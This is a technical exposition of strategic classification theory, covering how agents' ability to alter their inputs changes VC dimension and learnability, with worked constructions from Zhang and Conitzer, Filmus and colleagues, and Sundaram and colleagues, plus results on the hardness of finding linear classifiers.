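The answer is different for adversarially robust learning, a related problem in which an adversary replaces each input with whichever permitted alternative makes the classifier err, so inputs don't always move to gain acceptance. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) allowed k alternatives per input and gave a sample size that grows with k log k. Later work reduced this factor to log k. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed it in the realizable case by using bagging, a voting method.

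The same cannot happen in strategic classification, because the lower bound of Cohen and colleagues applies to improper learners such as majority votes. This is probably because a positive example reveals less in the strategic problem. In the realizable adversarial problem, some classifier in H labels every permitted version of each input correctly, so a positive example means that this classifier accepts all of them. In the strategic problem, a positive example means only that the best classifier accepts at least one point the agent can reach, and the learner isn't told which one.

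### The limit has to be common to all inputs

Zhang and Conitzer showed earlier that the strategic VC dimension can exceed the ordinary one by any amount. In their example, each classifier in H accepts exactly one natural number, so H has VC dimension 1. To reach a strategic VC dimension of n, they use the numbers from 0 to n − 1 as hubs and the next 2^n numbers as codes, one for each subset of the hubs. A hub can move to a code exactly when the code's subset contains that hub.

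For n = 2, the hubs are 0 and 1, and the code numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Hub 0 can move to 3 and 5, and hub 1 can move to 4 and 5. A classifier that accepts only 2 lets in neither hub, one that accepts only 3 lets in hub 0, one that accepts only 4 lets in hub 1, and one that accepts only 5 lets in both. The strategic class therefore shatters the two hubs. Each hub needs only two moves here, compared with four in the hub graph above.

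Each hub can reach half of the codes, which is 2^(n−1) numbers, so the number of moves grows quickly with n. Reaching a strategic VC dimension of 10 this way takes 512 moves per hub. The inequality in step 4 shows that some growth is unavoidable. If H has VC dimension 1 and H^N shatters ten inputs, at least one of those inputs must have 37 or more moves.

Zhang and Conitzer remark that similar constructions make the strategic VC dimension infinite. One way is to build the graphs for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on from disjoint sets of numbers and combine them into one graph. Every input then has only finitely many moves, but the strategic class shatters sets of every size and so cannot be learned. To guarantee learnability, there must be a single number k such that no input has more than k moves.

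Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier examples of this kind had not shown which property of the moves was responsible. They call the common limit necessary because some very easy classes become unlearnable without it. Other classes, such as cut-offs, can be learned without it. The limit doesn't restrict incoming arrows, so any number of agents may be able to reach the same point.

### Infinitely many moves

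As k goes to infinity, so does d log(kd), and the bound no longer rules anything out. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld note that the proof doesn't carry over to continuous graphs. It fails at the first step because the list of reachable points is infinite, so the growth function of H no longer limits the number of labellings. This happens with every continuous neighbourhood, even a short interval on the real line.

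Rounding makes the number of moves finite, but the bound then depends on how fine the rounding is. If borrowers can raise their credit scores by up to 20 points, there are 20 possible moves when scores are whole numbers and 2,000 when the bank records them to two decimal places. Borrowers can mislead the bank about as much as before, but the bound is higher, and each further decimal place raises it again. A useful result for continuous moves has to rely on something other than counting moves, particularly since Filmus and colleagues show that continuous moves can make a learnable class unlearnable.

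Infinitely many moves can also make learning easier. Zhang and Conitzer describe a financial institution that selects customers by their savings. Customers can understate their savings by moving money elsewhere before the statement date, but they can't overstate them. Suppose H contains every possible rule, so its VC dimension is infinite. A customer is accepted exactly when their savings are at least as large as some amount the institution accepts, so every strategic classifier is a threshold and the strategic VC dimension is 1. However, a non-profit that wants to serve only people with low savings can't exclude richer people, because they can understate their savings.

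The example works because the moves are transitive. Whenever moves are transitive and x can reach z, every strategic classifier that accepts z also accepts x, so the strategic class cannot shatter a set that contains both. Its VC dimension is therefore at most the size of the largest set of inputs in which no input can reach another. In the savings example, this size is 1 because the richer of any two customers can imitate the poorer. The bound holds for every base class and doesn't depend on k.

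If moves are not transitive, Zhang and Conitzer obtain a similar bound by allowing only "incentive-compatible" classifiers, under which no agent can gain by moving. In this bound, an input counts as reachable if a chain of moves leads to it. The number of examples again doesn't depend on the base class, but the restriction can exclude all the useful classifiers. For example, if the bank whose applicants can add up to 20 points to their scores accepts a score of 640, it must also accept 620, since applicants at 620 would otherwise gain by moving. It must then accept 600 for the same reason, and so on down the scale. So the bank can only use rules that accept everyone who scores lower than an accepted applicant.

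## Can equal, short moves make a learnable class unlearnable?

Zhang and Conitzer's example makes a class of VC dimension 1 unlearnable, but it uses a manipulation graph built for the purpose, in which each input has its own list of moves. A class of VC dimension 1 can also become unlearnable when every agent on the real line can move by up to the same distance r in either direction. A published rule then accepts everyone who starts within r of an accepted point, so each accepted region grows by r at both ends.

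### The conjecture that learnability survives

In 2025, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that under any norm cost, every learnable base class has a learnable strategic class. A norm cost measures a move by its length, so all neighbourhoods are balls of the same size, such as intervals on the line or discs in the plane. They had looked for a counterexample without success, and the increases in VC dimension they found were modest.

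One of their examples, in the plane, amounts to four classifiers that each accept a disc of radius 0.25. The centres are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The discs don't overlap, so the class has VC dimension 1. If agents can move by up to 0.75, each disc grows to radius 1. Of the agents at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two classifiers then accept one each, the third accepts both, and the fourth accepts neither, so the strategic class shatters the pair. With balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension can rise from 1 to about d, but not much further, because balls of a fixed size never shatter more than d + 1 points, which is 2 on the line.

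Filmus, Rosenfeld and colleagues disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Their first main theorem gives a class H on the real line with VC dimension 1 whose strategic class has infinite VC dimension for every radius r > 0. The conjecture also fails in higher dimensions, for every norm, because we can place the same accepted points and agents along a straight line. Whether an agent can reach an accepted point then depends only on the distance along that line.

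### Two agents and four classifiers

The smallest version of the construction has a radius of 1/3 and two agents, with agent 1 at 4/3 and agent 2 at 7/3. It has one classifier for each subset S of {1, 2}, and that classifier should accept exactly the agents whose numbers are in S.

| Subset S | Points that the classifier accepts | Agent 1, at 4/3, can reach 1 to 5/3 | Agent 2, at 7/3, can reach 2 to 8/3 |
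|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | reject | reject |
| {1} | 1.1 | accept | reject |
| {2} | 2.01 | reject | accept |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | accept | accept |

The integer part shows which agent can reach the point. The decimal digits encode S. The first is 1 if S contains 1, and the second is 1 if S contains 2.

No number appears twice among the accepted points, so the four positive sets are disjoint and the base class has VC dimension 1. It shatters the single point 1.1, which one classifier accepts and the others reject. To shatter two points p and q, it would need one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts p but not q, but no two classifiers accept the same point. The last two columns of the table, however, contain all four labellings of the agents, so the strategic class has VC dimension 2.

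The information about S is in the exact position of isolated points. Before anyone moves, the difference between 1.1 and 1.11 is enough to tell two classifiers apart. Movement widens these points to intervals of about 0.77 to 1.43 and 0.78 to 1.44, which overlap almost entirely, so both classifiers accept an agent at 4/3. Sets that were disjoint now share agents, and they can share them in every possible combination.

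The hub graph of Cohen and colleagues works the same way, with a private point for each pair of hub and code. In that graph, k moves per hub gave a strategic VC dimension of log k. Every interval, however short, contains infinitely many points, so shortening the moves doesn't limit the number of codes.

### Any number of agents

For n agents, Filmus and colleagues give a more flexible construction, which works for a whole range of radii from r′ to r.

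1. Place n agents, called anchors, more than 4r apart.
2. For each subset S of the anchors, choose one point for each anchor. If the anchor is in S, the point lies less than r′ away from it. If not, the point lies between r and 2r away.
3. Choose the points so that no two subsets share any of them. This is always possible, because each stretch of the line contains infinitely many points and there are only 2^n subsets.
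4. Let the classifier for S accept exactly the n points chosen for S.

Suppose the anchors are at 10 and 20, with r′ = 1/2 and r = 1. The classifier for the subset containing only the first anchor could accept 10.1 and 21.5. For every radius from 1/2 to 1, the agent at 10 can reach 10.1, but the agent at 20 can't reach 21.5.

The positive sets are again disjoint, so the base class has VC dimension 1. After movement, the classifier for S accepts exactly the anchors in S. The strategic class therefore shatters all n anchors. It contains only 2^n classifiers, so it can't shatter more than n points, and its VC dimension is exactly n.

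### One class for every radius

So far, each n needs its own class, and each class works only for some radii. For example, the four classifiers in the table need a radius close to 1/3. With a radius of 0.3, the agent at 7/3 can't reach 2.01. With a radius of 2, both agents can reach every accepted point, so none of the classifiers accepts just one of them.

The theorem requires a single class that works for all n and all radii, which Filmus and colleagues build from blocks. For every n ≥ 1 and every integer m, they take the construction above with n anchors, r = 2^(−m) and r′ = 2^(−m−1). Each block covers the radii between r′ and r, so for each n the blocks together cover all positive radii. Because the pairs (n, m) can be listed, the blocks can be placed one after another along the line, each far enough along to stay clear of the previous ones. H contains the classifiers of all the blocks.

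Since the blocks don't overlap, all the positive sets in H are disjoint and H still has VC dimension 1. A radius of 0.3 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so the blocks with m = 1 cover it. There is such a block for every n, and its strategic version shatters n anchors. Adding classifiers from the other blocks can't reduce what the class shatters, so the strategic class shatters sets of every size. The same argument works for any other radius. For a radius of 20, it uses the blocks with m = −5, which cover radii from 16 to 32.

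### What the learner faces

Without movement, this class is easy to learn in the realizable case. No two classifiers accept the same point, so a single positive example identifies the right classifier. If the sample contains no positive example, the learner can reject every point. With ε = δ = 0.05, 59 examples are enough. If at most 5% of the population is positive, rejecting every point is accurate enough, and if more than 5% is positive, the chance of seeing no positive example among 59 is below 5%.

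When agents can move, no number of examples is enough, because strategic learning of H is equivalent to ordinary learning of H^N, which has infinite VC dimension. A positive example no longer identifies the right classifier, because half the classifiers in a block accept a point near any given anchor. By the coin-flip argument for classes of infinite VC dimension, a learner with m examples has an expected strategic loss of at least 1/4 on some population spread over a block with 2m anchors, even if it is given the radius, the class and the positions of all the anchors.

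In the realizable case, the learner can still drive its strategic loss to zero on each fixed population as the sample grows. H is countable, so its classifiers can be listed along with their strategic versions. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) notes that every countable class has asymptotically consistent learners, even if its VC dimension is infinite. Here, the learner can go through the list and publish the first classifier whose strategic version fits the whole sample. A correct classifier has some finite place in the list, and enough data will rule out every faulty one before it. But the number of examples needed depends on the population, and the learner can't know it in advance, so the class is still not PAC learnable.

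### Where the coding idea comes from

Filmus and colleagues credit the idea of coding subsets in private points to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, which studies adversarially robust learning with shifts of up to a fixed distance. They say that their own construction for n anchors essentially recovers it on the line. In the 2019 construction, each classifier rejects only the points in its own set, called its "signature". The signatures are disjoint, so the VC dimension is at most 1. The adversary can cause errors on exactly the inputs near a point in the classifier's signature, and the signatures are placed so that every pattern of errors occurs. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, had already constructed classes whose VC dimension rises by any amount when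 an adversary can alter inputs.

For strategic agents, the labels have to be the other way round, because agents can simply step away from isolated rejected points.

Montasser and colleagues also joined classes for all sample sizes into one, but for a single fixed radius, whereas the class of Filmus and colleagues works for every radius at once. In the adversarial problem, the coding makes only proper learners fail, which must choose a classifier from H. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners succeed there whenever H has finite VC dimension, but in the strategic problem the coding makes them fail too.

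Earlier examples of unbounded growth in strategic classification relied on moves that differed between inputs, on agents who didn't all want acceptance, or on a different loss. In the new example, all agents have the same moves and want acceptance, and the loss is standard.

### Is the example too artificial to matter?

A lender would not screen applicants with a rule that accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call classifiers that accept a single point "quite unrealistic", which is why they used discs. In any one block, we could replace each accepted point with a tiny interval without changing the argument, but the intervals must become narrower as n grows so that more of them fit around each anchor.

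Filmus and colleagues concede that their examples "may look somewhat artificial", since they choose each positive set by hand to produce the shattering. They therefore give a second class, defined by one formula. For each whole number a, a classifier accepts one point between y and y + 1 for every nonzero whole number y, namely y + {√2·a·y}, where braces denote the fractional part. Because √2 is irrational, no two classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. With a radius of 1/4, four of these classifiers already shatter the agents at 1.5 and 2.5.

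| a | Accepted point between 1 and 2 | Accepted point between 2 and 3 | Agent at 1.5 | Agent at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 2.828 | accept | reject |
| 2 | 1.828 | 2.657 | reject | accept |
| 4 | 1.657 | 2.314 | accept | accept |
| 5 | 1.071 | 2.142 | reject | reject |

The proof shatters n agents by placing them halfway between whole numbers, at b₁ + 1/2, b₂ + 1/2 and so on, where each b is much larger than the one before. The position of the accepted point near b depends on the fractional part of b·{√2·a}. A slight change in {√2·a} hardly moves the accepted point near a small b, but moves the point near a much larger b through all its possible positions. The proof can therefore set the agents' decisions one after another. It works for every radius below 1/2.

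This answers the complaint that the class has to be hand-picked, but a bank still wouldn't use the rule. The rule needs a formula that can single out the whole numbers and so repeat a pattern forever. Formulas built only from arithmetic, comparisons and exp can't do this, and Filmus and colleagues prove that with such formulas, a learnable class stays learnable when inputs can move.

A more ordinary class can't be learned in a related model, where moves improve the agent and so can change the true label. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, use unions of two intervals. Agents start evenly spread from 0 to 1. Those in the outer quarters can move anywhere, and those in the middle half can't move. All points in the middle half are truly positive except one unknown point b, and all points outside it are negative. A sample almost surely misses b. If the learner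 accepts more than a quarter of the line, there is at least an even chance that it accepts some negative point, and in the worst case everyone from the outer quarters moves to that point. If it accepts less, it rejects at least half of the positive agents in the middle. Either way, the expected error is at least 1/4. As in the class of Filmus and colleagues, learning fails because of the exact position of a single point. But the moves here are far from equal, and the class would be learnable with the same moves if they didn't change the true labels.

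If all inputs on the line can move equally far, a learnable class can become unlearnable only if there is no limit on how many separate intervals its classifiers can accept. Equal moves widen accepted intervals and can merge them, but never split them. So if no classifier in H accepts more than t intervals, no strategic classifier does either, and unions of t intervals shatter at most 2t points. Cut-offs, single intervals and polynomial rules of limited degree therefore remain learnable.

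The inputs must also have an unlimited range. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that after movement, every accepted interval on the line is at least 2r long, so a limited range can hold only finitely many separate ones. Suppose credit scores run from 300 to 850 and applicants can add up to 20 points. Accepting a score lets in everyone up to 20 points below it, so a strategic classifier can accept at most 28 separate intervals. The strategic VC dimension is therefore at most 56, whatever the base class, even if the bank records scores with unlimited precision.

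Finally, the coding requires precise inputs. If the positive sets are disjoint, each of n shattered agents needs 2^(n−1) different accepted points within reach, one for each subset that contains the agent. With a radius of 1/3 and inputs recorded to two decimal places, an agent can reach at most 67 values, which is enough for n = 7 but not for n = 8. With six decimal places, the limit is n = 20.

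With two features, a limited range no longer helps. Suppose agents in the plane can move by up to 1, and two of them are at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0). A point directly above one agent, at a height between 0.995 and 1, is within that agent's reach but just beyond the other's. For each subset of the agents, let one classifier accept only the points directly above its members, at a height in this band that no other classifier uses. The positive sets are then disjoint, but the strategic class shatters both agents. Any number of agents can fit in the same short stretch if they are closer together and the band is narrower. A class on a small patch of the plane can therefore have VC dimension 1 and become unlearnable when everyone can move by the same distance.

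## What changes when different inputs can make different moves?

Equal moves made learning harder for classes that accept scattered, isolated points, which linear classifiers never do. With d features, a linear classifier accepts every input x with w·x + b ≥ 0, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. In the plane, it accepts everything on one side of a line. The class has VC dimension d + 1, which is 3 in the plane. Equal moves never raise the VC dimension, but moves that differ between agents can make it infinite with only two features. Sundaram and colleagues proved both results in a model where agents may differ in what they want and in their cost of moving.

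### Preferences and costs

As before, an agent at x who presents z has utility r·h(z) − c(x, z), but r can now vary between agents and can be negative. An agent with negative r wants a negative decision, as some people did under the early COVID-19 testing rules, and will move to z to get one if c(x, z) is at most |r|. Two agents with the same x but different r can therefore get different decisions, so the strategic classifiers label pairs (x, r).

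The learner has to know r for every training example, but not for future agents. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Sundaram and colleagues concede that this may look like a strong assumption but believe r can be estimated, for instance from how much a loan matters to an applicant. That seems optimistic if applicants have reasons to misstate how much the loan matters to them.

The cost of moving from x to z depends on the displacement v = z − x through a seminorm l. Doubling a displacement doubles its cost, reversing it leaves the cost unchanged, and two moves in a row never cost less than the direct one. If only staying put has zero cost, l is a norm, such as ordinary distance. Costs are uniform if every agent has the same l, and input-dependent if each agent has its own.

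### Uniform costs shift the boundary

Call w·x + b the score of x. Let l*(w) be the largest increase in score that an agent can buy for a cost of 1. An agent with r > 0 can then raise its score by r·l*(w) before the cost exceeds the benefit, so it gets in exactly when

w·x + b + r·l*(w) ≥ 0.

The formula also holds for negative r. Such an agent can lower its score by |r|·l*(w), so it gets a positive decision only if the lowered score is still at least zero.

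If all agents have the same r > 0, the boundary moves by a fixed amount. Suppose r = 1 and a university accepts applicants whose two test scores add up to at least 10. The effective pass mark then depends on how the cost combines changes in the two scores.

| Cost of changing the two scores | l*(w) | Effective pass mark | Mark to publish for an effective 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two changes | 1 | 9 | 11 |
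| Straight-line distance | 1.41 | 8.59 | 11.41 |
| Larger of the two changes | 2 | 8 | 12 |

For any norm, each linear classifier is the strategic version of a stricter one with the same weights. The strategic class is therefore the same as the original class, so movement raises neither the VC dimension nor the lowest possible error. But movement did raise the lowest possible error in the exam where only some students could hand in extra work.

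When r varies, the boundary no longer shifts by the same amount for every agent. On the number line, let agents at 0, 1 and 2 have preferences 4, 1 and 4, and let moves cost their length. If the learner publishes a cut-off of 3, the outer two agents get in and the middle one doesn't. No ordinary cut-off, in either direction, labels three points this way. But other labellings become impossible, because any linear rule that lets in the middle agent also lets in the agent at 0.

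This trade-off is general. For uniform costs and bounded preferences, Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension of linear classifiers is exactly

d + 1 − dim(V),

where V is the set of displacements that cost nothing. For a norm, V contains only the zero displacement and the dimension is d + 1. The upper bound in that case has a short proof.

1. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision, so we can scale every classifier until l*(w) = 1. Movement then adds r to an agent's score.
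2. Take n agents with n > d + 1. Their n scores depend linearly on only d + 1 numbers, the entries of w and b. There are therefore multipliers u₁, …, uₙ, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the scores is zero under every classifier.
3. After movement, the weighted sum is u₁r₁ + … + uₙrₙ, which is again the same for every classifier. By reversing all the signs if necessary, we can make this constant negative, or zero with at least one negative multiplier.
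4. No classifier can now reject exactly the agents with negative multipliers. If it did, the weighted sum would be at least zero, and above zero if any multiplier were negative, which contradicts step 3.

For the three agents above, the multipliers 1, −2 and 1 work, and the constant is 4 − 2 + 4 = 6. Reversing the signs gives −1, 2 and −1, so no classifier can reject the outer two agents and accept the middle one. The matching lower bound uses d + 1 agents who start so far apart that their moves don't matter.

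Free moves lower the dimension because they make some features useless. Suppose applicants can change a stated hobby score for free but have to pay to change a test score. If a rule gives the hobby score any weight, everyone can get the decision they want by changing that score. Only rules that ignore it can tell apart applicants who want the same decision. These rules are cut-offs on the test score in either direction, and they have VC dimension 2. The formula also gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. This assumes nobody has r = 0, since such applicants have no reason to use the free moves.

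### What varying preferences can still spoil

With mixed preferences, linear classifiers stay learnable, but the best of them may be worse than it would be without movement. In the journal version, Sundaram and colleagues give an example with four agents on a line. Those at −1 and −0.8 should be rejected, and those at 0.8 and 1 should be accepted. The inner two don't care about the decision, so they don't move. The agent at −1 would move up to 1.2 to be accepted, and the agent at 1 would move up to 1.2 to be rejected. A cut-off must lie between −0.8 and 0.8 to classify the inner two correctly. But if it is at most 0.2, the agent at −1 is accepted, and if it is above −0.2, the agent at 1 is rejected, so every such cut-off makes at least one mistake.

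A random choice between two cut-offs makes no mistakes. The learner announces that it will toss a fair coin, after the agents have moved, to choose between −0.3 and 0.3. For the agent at −1, moving to −0.3 costs 0.7 and gives half a chance of acceptance, worth 0.6. Moving to 0.3 costs 1.3 and gives certain acceptance, worth 1.2. Either move costs more than it gains, so the agent stays, as does its counterpart at 1.

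Once the learner randomises, a list of reachable points no longer fully describes the agents, because their behaviour also depends on how much they lose by each move. If they lose nothing by moving within reach, randomising can't help the learner achieve zero error, because whenever a random choice among classifiers makes no mistakes, at least one of those classifiers makes no mistakes on its own.

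Varying preferences can also raise the strategic VC dimension of non-linear classes without limit. Sundaram and colleagues show this with classifiers that each accept a single point. The accepted points are codes, one for each subset of the agents 1 to n. Agent i's cost to reach a code is i if the code's subset contains i, and i + 1 otherwise. These costs all fit a single metric, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

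For n = 2, let agent 1 have r = 1 and agent 2 have r = 2. Each agent can then move to exactly the codes that contain its own number, so the four classifiers produce all four labellings. They can't do this if both agents have the same r. With r = 1, agent 2 can't move to any code, and with r = 2, agent 1 can move to all of them. The base class has VC dimension 1, and so does its strategic class under any common positive preference, but with r = i for each agent i, the strategic class has VC dimension n.

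### How different costs make half-planes unlearnable

Linear classifiers can also become unlearnable if agents have different movement costs, even when they all want acceptance equally. Sundaram and colleagues give each agent in the plane its own norm, which determines the polygon of points it can reach. They choose the polygons so that, for any subset of them, some straight line cuts into those polygons and misses the rest.

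Eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are enough for two agents who both start at its centre. With angles measured anticlockwise from the right, the point at 0° stands for "accept agent 1 only", 45° for "accept both", 90° for "accept agent 2 only" and 135° for "accept neither". The other four points lie opposite these.

Agent 1's polygon is a narrow rectangle. Its corners include the two points whose labels include agent 1, at 0° and 45°. The other corners are the opposite points, at 180° and 225°, which are needed because a norm assigns the same length to a displacement and its reverse. Agent 2's rectangle has corners at 45°, 90°, 225° and 270°.

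There are four linear classifiers, one for each labelled direction. Each accepts the points that lie at least 0.9 from the centre in its direction, so it accepts one of the eight points and rejects the other seven.

| Direction | Agent 1 can get as far as | Agent 2 can get as far as | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.71 | agent 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 1 | both |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1 | agent 2 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 0.71 | neither |

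Without movement, no classifier could tell these agents apart, because they start at the same point. With movement, the strategic class shatters them.

For n agents, the construction uses 2ⁿ points on the circle, one for each labelling, and their opposites. Agent i's polygon has corners at each point whose labelling accepts i and at that point's opposite. Since the points lie on a circle, a line close enough to the edge can cut off any one of them alone. The classifier that accepts only this small slice lets in exactly the agents with a corner there. The strategic class of half-planes therefore shatters n agents for every n, so its VC dimension is infinite. By the equivalence between strategic and ordinary learning, no learner can succeed for all populations, even if it knows every agent's costs. The same construction shows that linear classifiers have infinite adversarial VC dimension, the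 analogous measure for agents who try to cause errors.

The agents don't need to share a starting point, although the proof gives them one and the journal version therefore attaches costs to agents instead of inputs. In the two-agent example, we can move agent 2 and its rectangle 0.05 to the right without changing any decision in the table. Each input then has a single neighbourhood. If we place such groups for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on far apart in the plane, one neighbourhood system makes the VC dimension infinite.

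The agents don't have to differ much either. With four agents, the circle has 32 points, 11.25° apart. If we extend each polygon just enough to include the disc of radius 0.98 around the centre, every agent can move between 0.98 and 1 in every direction, so their reach differs by at most about 2%. The only agents who can cross a line at distance 0.99 are still those with a corner beyond it. The strategic class shatters all four agents, whereas ordinary half-planes never shatter more than three points.

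For larger n, the differences between agents can be even smaller, but the accepted slices also have to be thinner. With ten agents, a slice that contains only one of the points is less than 0.000005 deep. High strategic VC dimensions of this kind therefore require very precise inputs, as with the coded points on the line. They also require irregular differences between agents. Filmus and colleagues show that half-planes stay learnable if, for example, an agent can move by a distance equal to its second coordinate.

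### Why simple neighbourhoods are not enough

The polygons become more complicated as n grows, and the family of polygons has infinite VC dimension. But a learnable class can become unlearnable even when the family of neighbourhoods has a small VC dimension. Filmus and colleagues give an example in which the class and the family of neighbourhoods both have VC dimension 1.

One example divides the real line into intervals from 0 up to but not including 1, from 1 up to but not including 2, and so on in both directions. An agent can move only within its own interval. Somebody at 1.5 can move down by up to 0.5 or up by less than 0.5, while somebody at 1.9 can move down by up to 0.9 or up by less than 0.1. The intervals don't overlap, so as a family of sets they shatter single points but no pairs, which gives them VC dimension 1. By this measure they are simpler than the neighbourhoods for the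 equal moves of the previous section, which have VC dimension 2.

The base class again stores information in the exact positions of accepted points. Each set S of positive whole numbers, finite or infinite, is assigned a different number α(S) between 0 and 0.1. The classifier for S accepts the point i + 1/2 + α(S) for each i in S. For example, if α for the set {1, 3} is 0.01101, its classifier accepts 1.51101 and 3.51101. Each classifier also accepts some points on the negative half of the line, so that it accepts something even if S is empty. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the base class has VC dimension 1.

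An agent at i + 1/2 can reach an accepted point in its interval exactly when S contains i. The strategic class therefore produces every labelling of the infinitely many agents at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on.

These moves are transitive, but transitivity guarantees learnability only if there is a limit on how many agents can be mutually out of reach. Here each interval adds another such agent. If inputs were confined to 20 of the intervals, the strategic VC dimension would be at most 20 for any base class, because agents in the same interval always get the same decision.

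### Input-dependent moves that do no harm

A class can also stay learnable when agents have very different moves available. Under the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, moving from x to z costs max(c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0), so the moves available to an agent depend on c₁(x). But if all agents value acceptance equally, every strategic classifier is a threshold on c₁(x), so the strategic VC dimension is at most 1, even if the base class contains every possible classifier.

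Sundaram and colleagues extend this to preferences of any size and either sign, as long as none is zero, and prove that the strategic VC dimension is at most 2. An agent can reach the points with c₂(z) ≤ c₁(x) + |r|, so of any two agents, one can reach everything that the other can. Among any three agents, at least two want the same decision. If the one with the smaller reach can get that decision, so can the other. This rules out one labelling of the pair, so no set of three agents can be shattered.

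The same nesting lowers the bound from 2 to 1, which contradicts the paper's claim that linear classifiers attain 2. If one agent wants acceptance and another wants rejection, both can reach the starting point of the agent with the smaller reach. If a classifier h accepts that point, the first agent can be accepted, and if h rejects it, the second can be rejected. No classifier can therefore give both agents the outcome they don't want, so the strategic class can't shatter this pair either.

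Agents with r = 0 have to be excluded because they never gain by moving. The classifier therefore labels them as it would in ordinary learning, and the VC dimension is again the full VC dimension of the base class.

Separable costs are a restrictive way to obtain this guarantee. Staying put costs nothing, so c₂(x) can't exceed c₁(x) for any x. This means that for any two inputs, the move in at least one direction is free. Sundaram and colleagues consider one student with 80 in maths and 95 in literature, and another with 95 in maths and 80 in literature. Under separable costs, at least one of them could imitate the other at no cost, whereas in reality both would probably have to work to do so.

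### Finding the best linear classifier

A finite strategic VC dimension guarantees that strategic ERM needs only a limited number of examples, but it doesn't guarantee that a computer can run it quickly. Even in ordinary linear classification, minimising the number of errors is NP-hard if no classifier fits the data perfectly. Sundaram and colleagues therefore study data that some linear classifier fits perfectly once the inputs have moved. When inputs can't move, linear programming finds such a classifier in polynomial time.

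When inputs can move, the difficulty of learning depends on who is more eager to be accepted, which r measures. Preferences are "adversarial" if everyone who should be rejected has r ≥ 0 and everyone who should be accepted has r ≤ 0. They are "essentially adversarial" if nobody who should be accepted has a higher r than anybody who should be rejected. This second condition is weaker, and it holds whenever everyone has the same r.

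| Costs | Preferences | Strategic VC dimension | Strategic ERM on separable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Essentially adversarial | at most d + 1 | polynomial time |
| Uniform | Arbitrary | at most d + 1 | NP-hard |
| Input-dependent | Adversarial | can be infinite | polynomial time |
| Input-dependent | Essentially adversarial | can be infinite | NP-hard |

When costs are uniform, we can again scale the classifier so that l*(w) = 1. It then has to satisfy w·x + b ≥ −r for every deserving agent and w·x + b < −r for every undeserving one. These conditions are linear, but l*(w) = 1 confines w to the surface of a ball, which standard methods for convex problems can't handle. We can instead allow the whole ball, l*(w) ≤ 1, and move the answer to the surface afterwards.

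This works for essentially adversarial preferences because we can choose a number ρ that is at least as large as every deserving agent's r and no larger than any undeserving agent's r. Adding ρ to both sides of the conditions gives

- w·x + (b + ρ) ≥ ρ − r for deserving agents, where the right-hand side is zero or positive;
- w·x + (b + ρ) < ρ − r for undeserving agents, where it is zero or negative.

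Multiplying w and b + ρ by the same number greater than 1 moves both left-hand sides further from zero, so all the conditions still hold. We can therefore scale both up until w reaches the surface.

If a deserving agent is more eager than an undeserving one, the enlargement can break a condition, and the problem becomes NP-hard even with ordinary distance as the cost. The proof uses d features and 2d + 3 agents to encode the partition problem, which asks whether d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Three agents force the numbers, weighted by the entries of w, to sum to zero. The other 2d agents keep each weight between −1/√d and 1/√d. Since w must have length 1, every weight must equal one of these two extremes, and its sign shows which group the corresponding number goes into. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights 1/√3, 1/√3 and −1/√3 work because 1 + 2 = 3.

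All agents in this proof want acceptance, so the hardness doesn't come from conflicting aims. It also remains when all agents value acceptance equally, if their costs can differ. An agent who values acceptance at 4 and whose cost is the full distance has the same reach as one who values it at 1 and whose cost is a quarter of the distance. We can therefore set r = 1 for every agent and scale each agent's cost to keep its reach the same. So even in the standard model, where all agents want acceptance equally, input-dependent norms can make linear classifiers unlearnable and ERM NP-hard.

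The hardness results apply to finding a linear classifier that fits the sample. Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether some other learning algorithm could be efficient. The proof needs as many features as there are numbers to split, so it does not show that problems with only two or three features are hard.

Adversarial preferences are easier because each agent's whole neighbourhood must lie on the correct side of the boundary, and this condition is convex whatever the agent's norm. A deserving agent who wants acceptance needs only one reachable point on the accepted side, and that condition is generally not convex.

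In the adversarial case with input-dependent costs, ERM is therefore fast, but at any sample size it may return a classifier that is wrong about at least half the population, even when a classifier without errors exists. Take 2m agents from the polygon construction, all of whom want acceptance and deserve rejection. A sample of m examples contains at most half of them. Some linear classifier keeps out everyone in the sample and lets in everyone else. It fits the sample perfectly, so an ERM algorithm may return it.

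When preferences are adversarial, linear classifiers with input-dependent costs can be learned despite their infinite strategic VC dimension, provided the learner may publish a rule that isn't linear. Adversarial preferences tie each agent's label to the sign of r, so the coin-flip argument for impossibility, which assigns labels at random, doesn't apply. The problem is then the adversarially robust one, for which Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners succeed whenever the base class has finite VC dimension. Their theorem allows every input its own set of moves.

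## How do moves reshape curved decision boundaries, and can they make a class simpler?

Lenders and employers also use non-linear models, such as neural networks, whose decision boundaries curve. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld analysed how these boundaries change when every agent can move a straight-line distance of up to α. The accepted region then grows by α in every direction, which only shifts a straight boundary but changes the shape of a curved one. Some boundaries cannot result from this movement, whatever rule is published.

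### What happens to a point on the boundary

Let α = 1, and suppose a published rule accepts the inside of a square with sides of length 10. Each side moves outwards by 1, because agents within that distance can step across it. Each corner becomes a quarter circle of radius 1, because it is the nearest accepted point for agents in a range of directions.

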